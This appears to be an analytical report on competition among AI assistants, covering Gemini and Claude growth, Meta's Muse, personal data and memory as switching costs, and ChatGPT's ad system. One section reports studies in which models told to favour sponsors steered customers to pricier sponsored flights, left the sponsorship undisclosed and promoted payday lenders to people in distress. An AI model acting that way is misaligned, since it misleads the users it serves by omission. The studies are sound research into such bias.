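Meta's own figure is also old. BitcoinMiningStock's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, a machine-written summary, again puts Meta AI at over a billion monthly users in October 2025, but The News in Data found no new total after May of that year. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that time per person on Meta AI had doubled since April, though it may have started very low.

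### Gemini's growth and Claude's

Gemini best supports the argument that platforms can gain users by putting an assistant inside apps people already use. It had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, 750 million by February 2026 and over a billion in August. Google has built it into Android, Chrome, Search and its office software, Workspace. Google has also been replacing the older Google Assistant with Gemini, and scheduled Assistant's shutdown on Android phones and watches for September. SiliconANGLE concluded that a meaningful share of Gemini's users got it by default rather than choosing to download it.

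Gemini's use on the iPhone gives a rough idea of how large that share could be. Google can't build Gemini into the iPhone as it can into Android, so most people who use it there have to download the app. Google counts more than 100 million active users on Apple's mobile devices, about a tenth of Gemini's total. Most of the others use it on Android or on a computer, though many of them may also have chosen it deliberately.

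Gemini's users also seem to be using it more. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, reported that Gemini's share of Americans' prompts to AI assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. The data come from an opt-in panel of 500,000 to 1 million people.

ChatGPT's use didn't necessarily fall, because total use was growing. If Americans sent 40% more prompts in June than in January, half of June's prompts would equal 70% of January's. ChatGPT's audience grew from 59 million to 99 million in the year to June.

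Over the same six months, Claude's share of prompts rose from 2% to 11%, even though Anthropic has no phone, browser, search engine or social network. Claude accounted for about two-fifths of the 22 percentage points that it and Gemini gained together. The News in Data cited an estimate by Similarweb, another research firm, that monthly users of Claude's mobile app rose from 9 million to 157 million in the year to August. Reach alone does not easily explain this growth, and it explains ChatGPT's success even less well.

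Claude lost some of its growth when its desktop conversations fell from nearly 40 million in April to 22.3 million in June, according to Keys. Gemini's use also slowed in early summer, so it's hard to tell whether an assistant built into apps people already use keeps its users better.

Sensor Tower's analysts attributed Gemini's growth to being built into Google's other products, and Claude's to its reputation as a tool for getting work done. InternetUA's account of their report also says that some people lost trust in ChatGPT after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Defense Department in February, and that by May an average of 17% of ChatGPT's daily users were seeing ads. People who left for those reasons could have gone to any rival.

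Google also improved its models during this period, which could have attracted people even without the Android default. A better test would compare Android and iPhone owners of similar age and income in the same country. If Gemini's share were much higher among Android owners, the default would be the most likely cause.

Gemini's growth has slowed, at least by Google's own numbers. Rijo calculated that Gemini gained about 50 million users, or 5%, between July and October. Google gave only round thresholds on both dates, so the true gain could be larger. On October 9, Google limited free users of the Gemini app to the lightest of the three models they had been able to choose. It gave no reason, but the change should lower its inference costs.

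### People who use several assistants

Comscore and Sensor Tower both describe people trying several assistants and moving between them, but their figures don't show how many people regularly use more than one. Sensor Tower's total of 2.4 billion users counts a person who used two assistants as two users. If that total represented 1.6 billion people, they would have used an average of 1.5 assistants each that month, but nobody has published the actual number of people.

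By placing an assistant inside an app people already use, a platform can gain users without taking them from a rival. Suppose someone sends ChatGPT 90 questions a month about work, and asks Gemini 10 about hotels and shoes because it is already on their phone. OpenAI and Google each count this person as a monthly user. ChatGPT gets 90% of the prompts, but Gemini may get most of the questions that advertisers will pay for.

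Time spent would help show which assistant people rely on. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. Divided among 2.4 billion users, that is about two and a half hours a month, or five minutes a day. This average is rough because the hours include apps that are not general assistants. It also combines all the companies, so it doesn't show whether people spend more time with Google or OpenAI.

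### Muse's first six weeks

Reports disagree about when Meta launched its agent. Veiga (2026) gave August in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, but Axios covered the announcement on September 8. Zuckerberg told investors on October 21 that Muse had been out for a month and a half, according to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). That fits September 8, six weeks earlier, better than August, which ended more than seven weeks earlier.

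By then more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and about a quarter of them, roughly 2.5 million, used it on any given day. That is a tiny part of Meta's daily audience, but most of those people live in countries where Muse was not yet available. Of the about 385 million people in the United States and Canada, around 2.6% had set up Muse and 0.7% used it on a given day.

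Ten million accounts in six weeks is still a fast start. Zuckerberg said Muse was keeping more than twice as many of its users as Threads, Meta's rival to X, had at the same stage. Muse also takes more effort to start using than a chatbot, since people have to set it up and may want to connect their email and calendar.

Meta has also held back a worldwide launch of Muse because it uses a great deal of computing power, according to Zuckerberg. He expects to make it at least ten times as efficient within a year, and Meta is building enough capacity to serve over a billion people. Until then, most people who use Meta's apps can't try Muse, so its first six weeks are weak evidence of how many eventually will.

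### Google's models in Apple's Siri

A company can also reach people through another company's products. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models, including those for a more personal version of Siri, on Google's Gemini models. This could bring Google's technology to iPhone owners who never download the Gemini app.

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on the iPhone, but Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for technology used in Siri. This arrangement makes Google a supplier, and it gets much less from it than from being the default search engine. People still talk to Siri, and Apple decides how it looks, what it remembers and whether it carries ads.

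The arrangement makes it harder for OpenAI to get the same position. Apple had been letting Siri pass some questions to ChatGPT since December 2024, which gave OpenAI a little access to Apple's users. But Google's position isn't secure either, because Apple could replace Gemini with another company's model, or with one it built alone, without iPhone owners having to change anything.

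## What personal data adds to an assistant

Someone who opens Gemini for the first time may already have ten years of email stored with Google. The third step in the argument is that such data makes a platform's assistant more useful and harder to leave. People who make this argument often confuse this claim with another, that an assistant with more users gets better for everyone.

If thousands of people mark an answer about tax forms as wrong, the company can correct its model and improve later answers for everyone, including new users. Economists call this across-user learning. If an assistant finds a flight booking in one person's email, only that person gets a better answer, which is called within-user learning. Hagiu (2024) writes in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* that across-user learning creates data network effects, while within-user learning creates switching costs that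 grow with use.

### Which kind of data keeps out rivals

The economists Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms that improve their products by learning from customers. In a 2020 draft of the paper, the value of a product to a user is:

value = s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value before any learning, N is the amount of past use the firm has learned from, and f(N) is the value that this learning adds. Once N is large enough, f stops rising.

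An incumbent usually starts with more data than its rival. Both firms set prices in every period, and either can charge less than its costs to attract customers and learn from them. The rival wins if its product is better enough without data:

s(rival) − s(incumbent) ≥ Δ

Δ is the incumbent's data advantage. Suppose both firms learn at the same rate and the incumbent has already learned all it can. Then Δ is a weighted average of how far the rival would lag in each future period if it started winning customers now, with less weight on later periods.

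Suppose data can add at most 10 points of value, the rival starts with none, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. If the rival gains one point per period, it catches up in ten periods and Δ is about 4.1 points. If it gains five points per period, it catches up in two and Δ is about 1.5. A rival whose product was 2 points better without data would lose in the slow case and win in the fast one, although data can add up to 10 points in both.

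An incumbent's advantage shrinks when extra data soon adds little. Hagiu and Wright give the example of smart thermostats in *Is knowledge power?*, a plain-language account of their work. A thermostat quickly learns what temperatures a household likes, so Google's Nest, which was first to the market, now has strong competitors. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which deals mainly with robotics, also treats how long extra data stays useful as central to competition.

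The condition for winning is the same for both kinds of learning, but the winner earns more from across-user learning. With within-user learning, customers expect to lose bargaining power once a firm knows them well, so the firm must offer them a better price at the start. With across-user learning, one person's choice has no noticeable effect on what either firm learns, so the firm doesn't have to offer that better price.

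Most people pay nothing for an assistant. If both firms must charge exactly zero, the rival can't pay people to join. With across-user learning, people then choose whichever product is better today, so the rival in the example would have to be 10 points better no matter how quickly it could catch up. With within-user learning, it would still need only 4.1 or 1.5 points, as long as people think ahead about how useful it will become to them. In practice, a rival can still offer a kind of discount, such as a more expensive model or more messages for free.

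A firm whose product learns from all its users and also adapts to each one is best protected from competitors. Hagiu and Wright show that people then have a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose, even if it's free and they can leave at any time. They know leaving will become harder as the product adapts to them, so they want to start with the one that will improve most. The draft suggests that Google Search benefits from this.

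The model simplifies a good deal. All customers choose the same firm in any period, whereas many people use two or three assistants.

Evidence that across-user learning protects market leaders is also mixed. ICLE, a think tank that generally argues against stronger antitrust rules, wrote that there was "scant empirical evidence" for data network effects. The small gain that Allcott and colleagues expected Bing to get from Google's search data fits that view. But *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) found in simulations that even a small data advantage led to a large difference in market share when firms competed while they learned. Earlier studies of learning without competition had found that a little extra data made no significant difference.

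Assistants may also learn less from each use than search engines do. Hagiu counts Google Search among the few products with a naturally strong feedback loop, because ordinary use gives clear signals about what people want. It's harder to tell from a chat whether the answer helped, and developers have added thumbs-up buttons and asked users to choose between two answers.

### What Google and Meta hold

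According to Hagiu and Wright, learning from each customer's own data helps a firm keep its customers but gives it no advantage in winning new ones. Their model assumes the data comes from the product itself. Google's data comes from Gmail, Maps, YouTube and other services, so Gemini can draw on years of records about someone who has never used it. In the model, that person would count as a customer the firm had already learned a lot about.

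| Data | Who holds it | A question it could help with | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | Google, for Gmail users | When do I need to leave for my flight? | The user connects the account |
| Photos | Google, for users of Google Photos | What is the number on my licence plate? | The user uploads them |
| Search, map and video history | Google | What was that café I looked up in May? | The user downloads it and hands it over |
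| Friends, likes and follows | Meta | What might my sister want for her birthday? | Mostly by asking the user |
| Purchases | Shops, with copies of receipts in email | Which ink fits my printer? | The user connects the email account |

A large archive doesn't always contain the data an assistant needs. Hagiu and Wright cite x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to the company behind Grok) that built an AI agent to arrange meetings by email. In 2015, an interviewer asked x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, whether Google's data from Gmail and Calendar was a threat. He replied that Google had no data set for this task, because its archives contained no negotiations between an agent and a person.

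### From an inbox to an answer

Google's Personal Intelligence gives a model access to users' stored data. Google launched it on January 14, 2026, for paying subscribers in the United States. It later offered the feature there in AI Mode and began extending it to free users of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome, according to Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*.

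The process begins with permission. The connections are off by default, and users choose which ones to turn on. Google lists four groups of services:

- Workspace, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive
- Google Photos
- saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping
- YouTube history

Google also encourages people to opt in, often enough to give Android Central the headline *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

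When a user asks a question, the model works out what information it needs and searches for it. *Building Personal Intelligence*, a technical paper from Google (Venkatachary, 2026), gives the example of someone who wants restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini looks in recent emails for the hotel reservation and flight times, then for past restaurant bookings that show what the person likes. It uses dense retrieval, which finds passages close in meaning to the query even if they share no words with it.

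Gemini then has to fit what it finds into the prompt. Gemini 3, the model in use at the launch, could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but a person's emails and photos often exceed that limit "by orders of magnitude", according to Venkatachary. Google therefore selects and condenses the relevant items, a technique it calls context packing, and the model writes its answer from the result.

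An assistant can also keep a memory of its own. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) distinguishes what a model has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from records outside it, such as chat logs, user profiles and searchable databases. Gemini can use past chats and corrections such as "I prefer window seats". A company that keeps such facts outside the model can switch to a newer model without making people start again.

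Personal Intelligence also contributes to across-user learning. Google says it doesn't train Gemini directly on anyone's Gmail inbox or photo library. It does train on prompts and responses and, according to Venkatachary, on summaries, excerpts and inferences that help answer the prompts. Woodward (2026), a Google vice-president, says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that the aim is to teach the model how to find a licence plate number when asked, not the number itself.

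Meta makes a similar case for its own data. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that an assistant would be more valuable if it understood a person's history, interests, content and relationships, and that Meta was well placed to offer this. When Meta launched a separate Meta AI app in April 2025, it said the assistant could use profile details and the content people liked or engaged with, starting in the United States and Canada.

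Meta's data covers tastes and friendships more than appointments and bookings. Meta also can't read personal WhatsApp messages, which are end-to-end encrypted, unless someone shares them with its assistant. For many Muse users, connecting an email account means giving Meta's agent access to data held by Google.

### Whether the answers are better

Little public evidence shows that personal data improves an assistant's answers. Neither Woodward's post nor Venkatachary's paper reports how often people preferred a personalized answer, or how often the personal data led to a mistake. Woodward instead describes buying tyres for his minivan. Gemini suggested all-weather tyres after finding photos of family road trips, and it read the licence plate number from another picture while he stood in line.

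Finding the plate number is a clear gain, because no model could have guessed it. The tyre advice is harder to judge, because a shop assistant might have recommended the same tyres after asking one question about how he used the car.

Venkatachary is more open about errors. Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, recommend heavy metal concerts to someone who bought tickets for their brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It also sometimes overlooks corrections, and may recommend another steakhouse a week after a user says they don't usually eat steak.

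Extra data can therefore make an answer worse. Hagiu and Wright's model doesn't allow for this, because f never falls as data increases. A Tom's Guide reviewer wrote in *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* that Gemini focused more on the question without the feature. That is one person's impression, but it suggests a drawback that counting connected apps would miss.

The evidence from web search is firmer. Hagiu and Wright cite a 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues, which found that search results improved with more data on previous searches and that personalized information was particularly valuable. But search engines mostly use this data to rank pages, and it is easier to skip a badly ranked page than to spot a wrong assumption in an itinerary.

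A good test would give people two answers to each of their own questions, one that used their personal data and one that didn't, without telling them which was which. It would need to cover ordinary requests as well as the ones Google chose to demonstrate. Personal data doesn't improve an answer about how vaccines work, so the overall gain depends on how many questions are about the person asking.

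Better general models could also make some personal data less valuable. Hagiu and Wright point out that people once had to train speech-recognition software on their own voices. Developers later trained systems on large collections of other people's speech, and these systems needed little or no adjustment for a new speaker. Similarly, a model may become good at inferring someone's preferred tone or level of detail from a single message, but it would still need access to their records to find a booking number.

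### Memory as a switching cost

An assistant that remembers someone's job, family and past projects saves them from explaining these again. If they switch, they lose that convenience until the new assistant has learned as much. If memory saved a person two minutes a day and a rival took 30 days to catch up at a steady pace, they would lose about 30 minutes in total by switching. If the rival's better answers saved them one minute a day, they would make up that time in a month.

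Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, expects leaving an assistant to be much harder. He argues that an assistant's value grows faster than the depth of its memory, because it can draw insights from connections between memories, and that leaving could feel like "a cognitive amputation". He has no data on this, but suggests that researchers measure how long people take to work as well with a new assistant as they did with the old one, and whether people stay longer with assistants that have memory.

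The benefit of memory could also level off quickly. An assistant can learn a person's diet, job and children's names in a few conversations, and the hundredth fact is probably less useful than the tenth. Its memory of years of work on the same book or business would be harder to replace. How much people lose by switching assistants is therefore likely to vary a great deal, with the heaviest users losing the most.

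Some people may stay with an assistant even if they would lose little by switching, because its memory of them is one more reason to put off the decision.

An assistant's memory of its users protects OpenAI from competition, as it does Google and Meta. Many ChatGPT users have built up a long chat history that isn't in Google's archive of their email. Google and Meta have the advantage in records from other services, but OpenAI may have more records of how people use an assistant.

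### When a data loop tips a market

A data loop could, in theory, give the whole market to one company. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model such a loop among competing AI developers. Old data loses value as people's questions change. The market tips to one firm if:

η / μ > Ω*

η is the rate at which a firm turns use into good training data, μ is the rate at which that data goes out of date, and Ω* is a threshold. In words, one firm takes over if developers learn from their users fast enough relative to how quickly the lessons expire.

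Zhang and Zhang simulated a market of four firms and gave one of them 10% more data at the start. When η/μ was below about 1.5, the lead faded and the firms ended up with equal shares. Above 1.5, the lead grew until that firm had nearly the whole market, whatever its competitors spent on research.

It isn't possible to check which side of the threshold real companies are on. The paper sets the ratio at 1.2 in its standard case because that is below the threshold, and does not estimate it from any company's data. The threshold value of 1.5 also depends on the units in which the model measures data and use.

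The paper's algebra doesn't support that number either. Zhang and Zhang give a longer version of the condition, which compares the strength of the data loop with the forces that hold it back. With their standard values, and data stocks at the steady level the model implies, the loop's strength is 1.58 and the resistance is 0.6. The condition therefore predicts that the market will tip, but they describe the same case as stable.

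The condition also applies only to learning across users. The customers in the model are software developers who pay for access to AI models, and each firm pools their data. Personal memory works differently, because one person's history with Gemini doesn't make Gemini better for a neighbour. A market for assistants with strong memory could therefore stay divided among several companies, each with users who are reluctant to leave. The exception would be a company that already held personal records for most of the public, as Google nearly does in some countries.

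### Taking memory to another assistant

Switching assistants is easier if people can take their history with them. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users download their chats since 2023, but a large file of old conversations is of little use until another assistant can read it. People can more simply ask the old assistant to write out everything in its memory, then paste the result into the new one. Anthropic introduced this kind of memory import for Claude in October 2025. Google followed in March 2026 with tools that bring memories and past chats from other assistants into Gemini.

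Even a partial import can greatly reduce the time lost to switching. If an import carried over half of the memory's value in the earlier example, the new assistant would start half as far behind and catch up in half the time, so the time lost would fall from 30 minutes to seven and a half.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect for businesses in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their model, a company that builds an app on one developer's AI model gets better at working with that model, which makes switching less attractive. When the company can reuse that experience with a rival's model, the developer finds it harder to keep the customer.

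An agent could do much of the remaining work by requesting the export, picking out what still matters and setting up the new assistant, while the user did little more than approve each connection. If agents became good at this, users' forgetfulness and laziness would protect incumbents less than in the Bing experiment.

Someone who imports an old assistant's memory into a new one would still have to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as agents make tasks easier to carry out, people's time to verify the work becomes the scarce resource. The imported memory might include a diet the person gave up years ago or leave out an allergy, and they may not notice until the new assistant books an unsuitable restaurant.

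Chat exports also leave out the archives that give Google its head start. A rival can ask users to connect their Gmail accounts, but Google sets the technical terms for outside apps' access, within legal limits. Gemini users can connect several Google services with one tap, and Woodward says not having to send sensitive data elsewhere is "a key differentiator." For email at least, Google's advantage may come more from how easily users can grant it access than from being the only company that can use the data.

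## How conversations are used to sell ads

The argument's fourth step is that conversations make ads more valuable because they reveal more about a person than a search does. Someone who would type only "family tent" into a search engine may tell an assistant that they have two small children, expect a wet week in June and can spend up to $300.

### From a question to an ad

OpenAI explained how its ad system works in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarized the account. Suppose someone on the Free tier describes the camping trip to ChatGPT, asks which features matter in heavy rain, and then writes "Which would you get?" The last message doesn't mention tents, so the system has to read several messages together. It works roughly like this:

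1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to look for matching ads.
2. A language model that OpenAI trained for the job interprets the conversation and nominates candidates, perhaps two tents and an outdoor shop.
3. Other checks cover relevance and likely engagement, and filters remove ads that break OpenAI's policies, miss the advertiser's target audience or have used up their budget.
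4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A final check drops any ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and ChatGPT shows the labelled ad below its reply.

The services, models and code that choose ads are separate from those that write the answer, so if the ad system is slow or fails, the person still gets a reply, but without an ad.

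Advertisers can supply "context hints" that describe the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. These hints help match ads to conversations but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular one. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported that OpenAI may also rewrite headlines, translate text or adjust links to make an ad more relevant, and that not all advertisers like this.

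Advertisers don't see the conversations. OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to give them only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics, such as health and politics, and from accounts it believes belong to minors.

### A small auction

OpenAI's help page calls its method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Advertisers state the most they will pay, either per click or per thousand views, and the system also considers how well each ad fits. OpenAI has not published the exact weights. A common version of such an auction multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click:

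score = bid per click × predicted click rate

The score is the most the company could expect to earn from showing that ad once. Here is an invented auction for the camping conversation, with bids in the range of $3 to $5 that OpenAI recommends:

| Advertiser | Highest bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury tent maker | $5 | 0.5% | 2.5 cents |
| Outdoor shop | $4 | 0.8% | 3.2 cents |
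| Family tent maker | $3 | 1.2% | 3.6 cents |

The family tent maker wins with the lowest bid because people are more likely to click on its ad. In a second-price auction, it pays just enough to match the runner-up's score of 3.2 cents. Dividing that by the 1.2% chance of a click gives a price of about $2.67 per click. OpenAI would earn an average of 3.2 cents each time it showed the ad.

The conversation is valuable because it improves the predictions. If the system knew nothing about the budget or the children, it might give all three ads the same predicted click rate. The luxury tent maker would then win and pay the outdoor shop's bid of $4 per click. But people with $300 to spend would click on its ad only 0.5% of the time, so OpenAI would earn 2 cents per showing. Knowing more about this person raises OpenAI's revenue per showing by 60%.

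More detail can also reduce revenue if it leaves too few bidders. If the family tent maker were the only suitable advertiser, no second bid would set the price, and the company would pay only OpenAI's minimum. A new ad business therefore needs many advertisers as well as good predictions. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI now also takes bids through two outside companies' ad-buying software. Google and Meta already have millions of advertisers, so they are more likely to have several bidders for an unusual request.

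A more relevant ad can still lose to one with a higher bid. In the example, the luxury tent maker would win by offering more than $7.20 per click. When the test began in February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant ad first. It introduced bidding per click in May (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

### Contextual ads and profile ads

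A tent ad below a conversation about tents is a contextual ad. If the same person asks about a tax form the next day and sees a tent ad because of the earlier conversation, that is a profile ad. OpenAI's system always uses the current conversation to choose ads, and if the user has left ad personalization on, it can also use past chats, memory and earlier responses to ads.

Thompson argues that profile ads shown elsewhere are a better business for an assistant than contextual ads. A contextual ad creates a visible conflict of interest, because the company earns money from a tent maker while advising someone on tents. Even if the advice is honest, the person has a reason to doubt it. If the company shows the tent ad on Instagram or YouTube instead, no advertiser is paying to appear beside the advice. Google and Meta can do that much more easily than OpenAI.

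Moving ads out of the conversation may make an assistant look more impartial, but the company still has an interest in what users say. If it sells ads based on user profiles, its assistant would have less reason to recommend one tent over another, but more reason to ask about someone's income, children and plans. Such questions often improve the advice too, so it would be hard to tell whether they were meant to help the user or to collect data for ads.

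Contextual ads also have an advantage in timing. Someone asking about a hotel for tonight will have booked a room by the time a hotel ad appears in their feed tomorrow. Profile ads are better suited to products people weren't already looking for, which account for much of Meta's advertising.

Meta began using people's interactions with its AI features to personalize ads across its apps in December 2025. A person who asks Meta AI about hiking routes may later see ads for boots on Instagram. When it announced the change, Meta excluded conversations about sensitive subjects, including religion, politics, health and sexual orientation. The exclusions cover subjects rather than everything a conversation might imply. For example, a request for quiet restaurants with step-free access may reveal something about a person's health without mentioning it.

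Google reports using both the query and the generated answer to choose ads for AI Overviews, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). The answer can create a chance to advertise when the query alone does not. For example, someone who asks how to get red wine out of a carpet has not mentioned a product, but if the answer recommends a carpet cleaner, Google can match an ad to that recommendation.

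In the profit formula for a free user, this raises b, the share of queries that show buying intent. It also gives Google a reason to prefer answers that mention things to buy. There is no public evidence that this incentive influences how Google writes its answers.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what 23 models do when a company asks them to promote something. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt, which holds the company's instructions to the model, encouraged it to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

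Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer.

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline and asked the assistant to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. The models misled customers mostly by leaving things out. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time.

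Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had chosen, but in about 98% of the cases where it mentioned the sponsored flight, it didn't disclose the sponsorship. A company that tested only for biased wording would miss this lack of disclosure.

Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the system prompt told them to serve only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time.

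In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also tested adding a short request to the customer's message. The table gives the share of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the customer | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
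|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The table request worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the table helped. The instruction would also be less useful for choices where price matters less, such as choosing a tent or a therapist.

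Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In another experiment, they told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, then had a user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models mentioned the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. In a similar test, Wu and colleagues had found a rate of 71% for GPT-5.1.

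Maier and colleagues did not try the table request in this experiment, but they argue that someone in financial distress cannot realistically compare offers, so they think safety training is the only protection left. They counted replies by searching for the lenders' names and a few related phrases, so the count included replies that warned against the loans. They read 30 replies and judged such warnings rare, though 30 is too few to be sure.

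The exact percentages in these studies are also uncertain because another AI model usually decided what each reply had recommended. When Maier and colleagues gave the same replies to three different judges, the judges counted 47%, 65% and 71% of them as recommending the sponsored flight. The effect of the table request is more certain, since all three judges found that fewer than 2% of replies still recommended the sponsored flight after it.

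In the replication, raising the airline's commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations by about 80 points. This should concern anyone relying on a model not to favor sponsors, because its recommendations depended far more on whether the customer could afford the expensive flight than on how much the company would earn from it.

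### Whether ads change ChatGPT's answers

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to promote products. OpenAI says it does not do this in ChatGPT. It promised in February that ads would not influence answers, and repeated the promise in August. OpenAI executive Asad Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The experiments therefore show how easily a company could bias an assistant's answers, not whether OpenAI has done so.

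Keeping ads out of the answer is a design choice. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) instead proposes selling influence over the text itself. Its method identifies parts of a model that affect how strongly the model recommends a brand, then lets advertisers bid to have those parts turned up. In tests, turning them up further made the brand more prominent in the model's answers. The proposal includes a penalty for making answers worse, but users would not see a separate ad that they could ignore.

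Even if OpenAI keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers, it could still use ad revenue to decide how to train the next model. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy first if its developer had trained it to earn advertising revenue. There is no evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT's main model this way, and the company promises that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user.

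Nobody appears to have published an outside audit of this promise. *Ads for Agents* (2026) instead measures ads from the outside tools that AI agents can connect to. These ads would not need to pass through the assistant developer's own ad system, so keeping that system separate from the answers would not be enough to stop them.

Researchers could audit ChatGPT without OpenAI's help. Free users can turn ads off in return for fewer messages, so researchers could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers recommend companies that advertise in ChatGPT. They would need about 1,100 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 20% to 25%.

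Even if the two groups got the same answers, training could have changed the model for everyone. Researchers could look for that by tracking how often ChatGPT recommended a company before and after it started advertising, and comparing the change with results for similar companies that didn't advertise. But companies often start advertising when they launch a new product, and the product might lead to more recommendations anyway.

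In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a new type of ad that is closer to the experiments. It announced them in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. People who click on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. They might reasonably expect the agent to favour its sponsor, just as they would expect a shop assistant to favour the shop. But the agent appears inside ChatGPT, where people are used to getting independent advice, so they need to notice that they are now talking to a different agent.

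### Labels and trust

People are not good at noticing ads inside an answer. For an early study, *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its replies. They gave each of 179 people a version with no ads, hidden ads or labelled ads, without telling them beforehand that it might advertise. Many failed to notice the ads, and those who used the ad versions based on GPT-4o rated the chatbot as more helpful. Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so small differences between them mean little.

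User satisfaction is a poor test of whether an assistant's answers are independent of advertising, because people who can't detect a biased recommendation have no reason to trust the assistant less. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It did not publish those measures, and even accurate ones would not show that the answers were independent.

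Labels can help people recognize an ad, but they can also make the whole assistant seem less neutral. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which labelling a product as an ad reduced trust in the AI when the user had asked for the product. A company therefore has a commercial reason to make its labels easy to miss. Users may also be right to trust the AI less when they learn from a label that someone paid for what they are seeing.

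Where the ad appears also matters. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared these versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and made 18,576 judgments in total. The researchers converted these into preference scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so a score of 0.25 is average.

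When ads were unlabelled, people preferred one late in the answer to one after it, by 0.35 to 0.28. When ads were labelled, they preferred the one after the answer, by 0.36 to 0.25. Readers apparently minded an ad inside the answer only when they knew it was an ad. Labelled ads after the answer also did best when people said which ad they would be more likely to click.

This finding favours OpenAI's design, which places a labelled ad below the reply. If these stated preferences match what people do, advertisers would gain nothing by moving the labelled ad into the answer. The study doesn't show how much a label reduces clicks, because participants never compared a labelled ad with an unlabelled one. It also doesn't show whether ads change the advice, because the researchers kept the answer the same throughout.

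Survey results on how people will react are mixed. Zappi, a market-research firm, surveyed 1,000 American users for *AI assistant ads*, and 82% said they would trust ads in assistants at least as much as ads in Google Search. Someone who distrusts both kinds of ad could also give that answer. EMARKETER's *Most genAI users reject AI ads and shopping agents alike* cites a January 2026 survey in which 46% of American assistant users resisted both AI ads and AI agents that shop for them.

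The AI search company Perplexity was among the first to add ads, but it has started to move away from them. Its executives said ads could make users "start doubting everything", according to Quartz. The company is now focusing on subscriptions and business customers.

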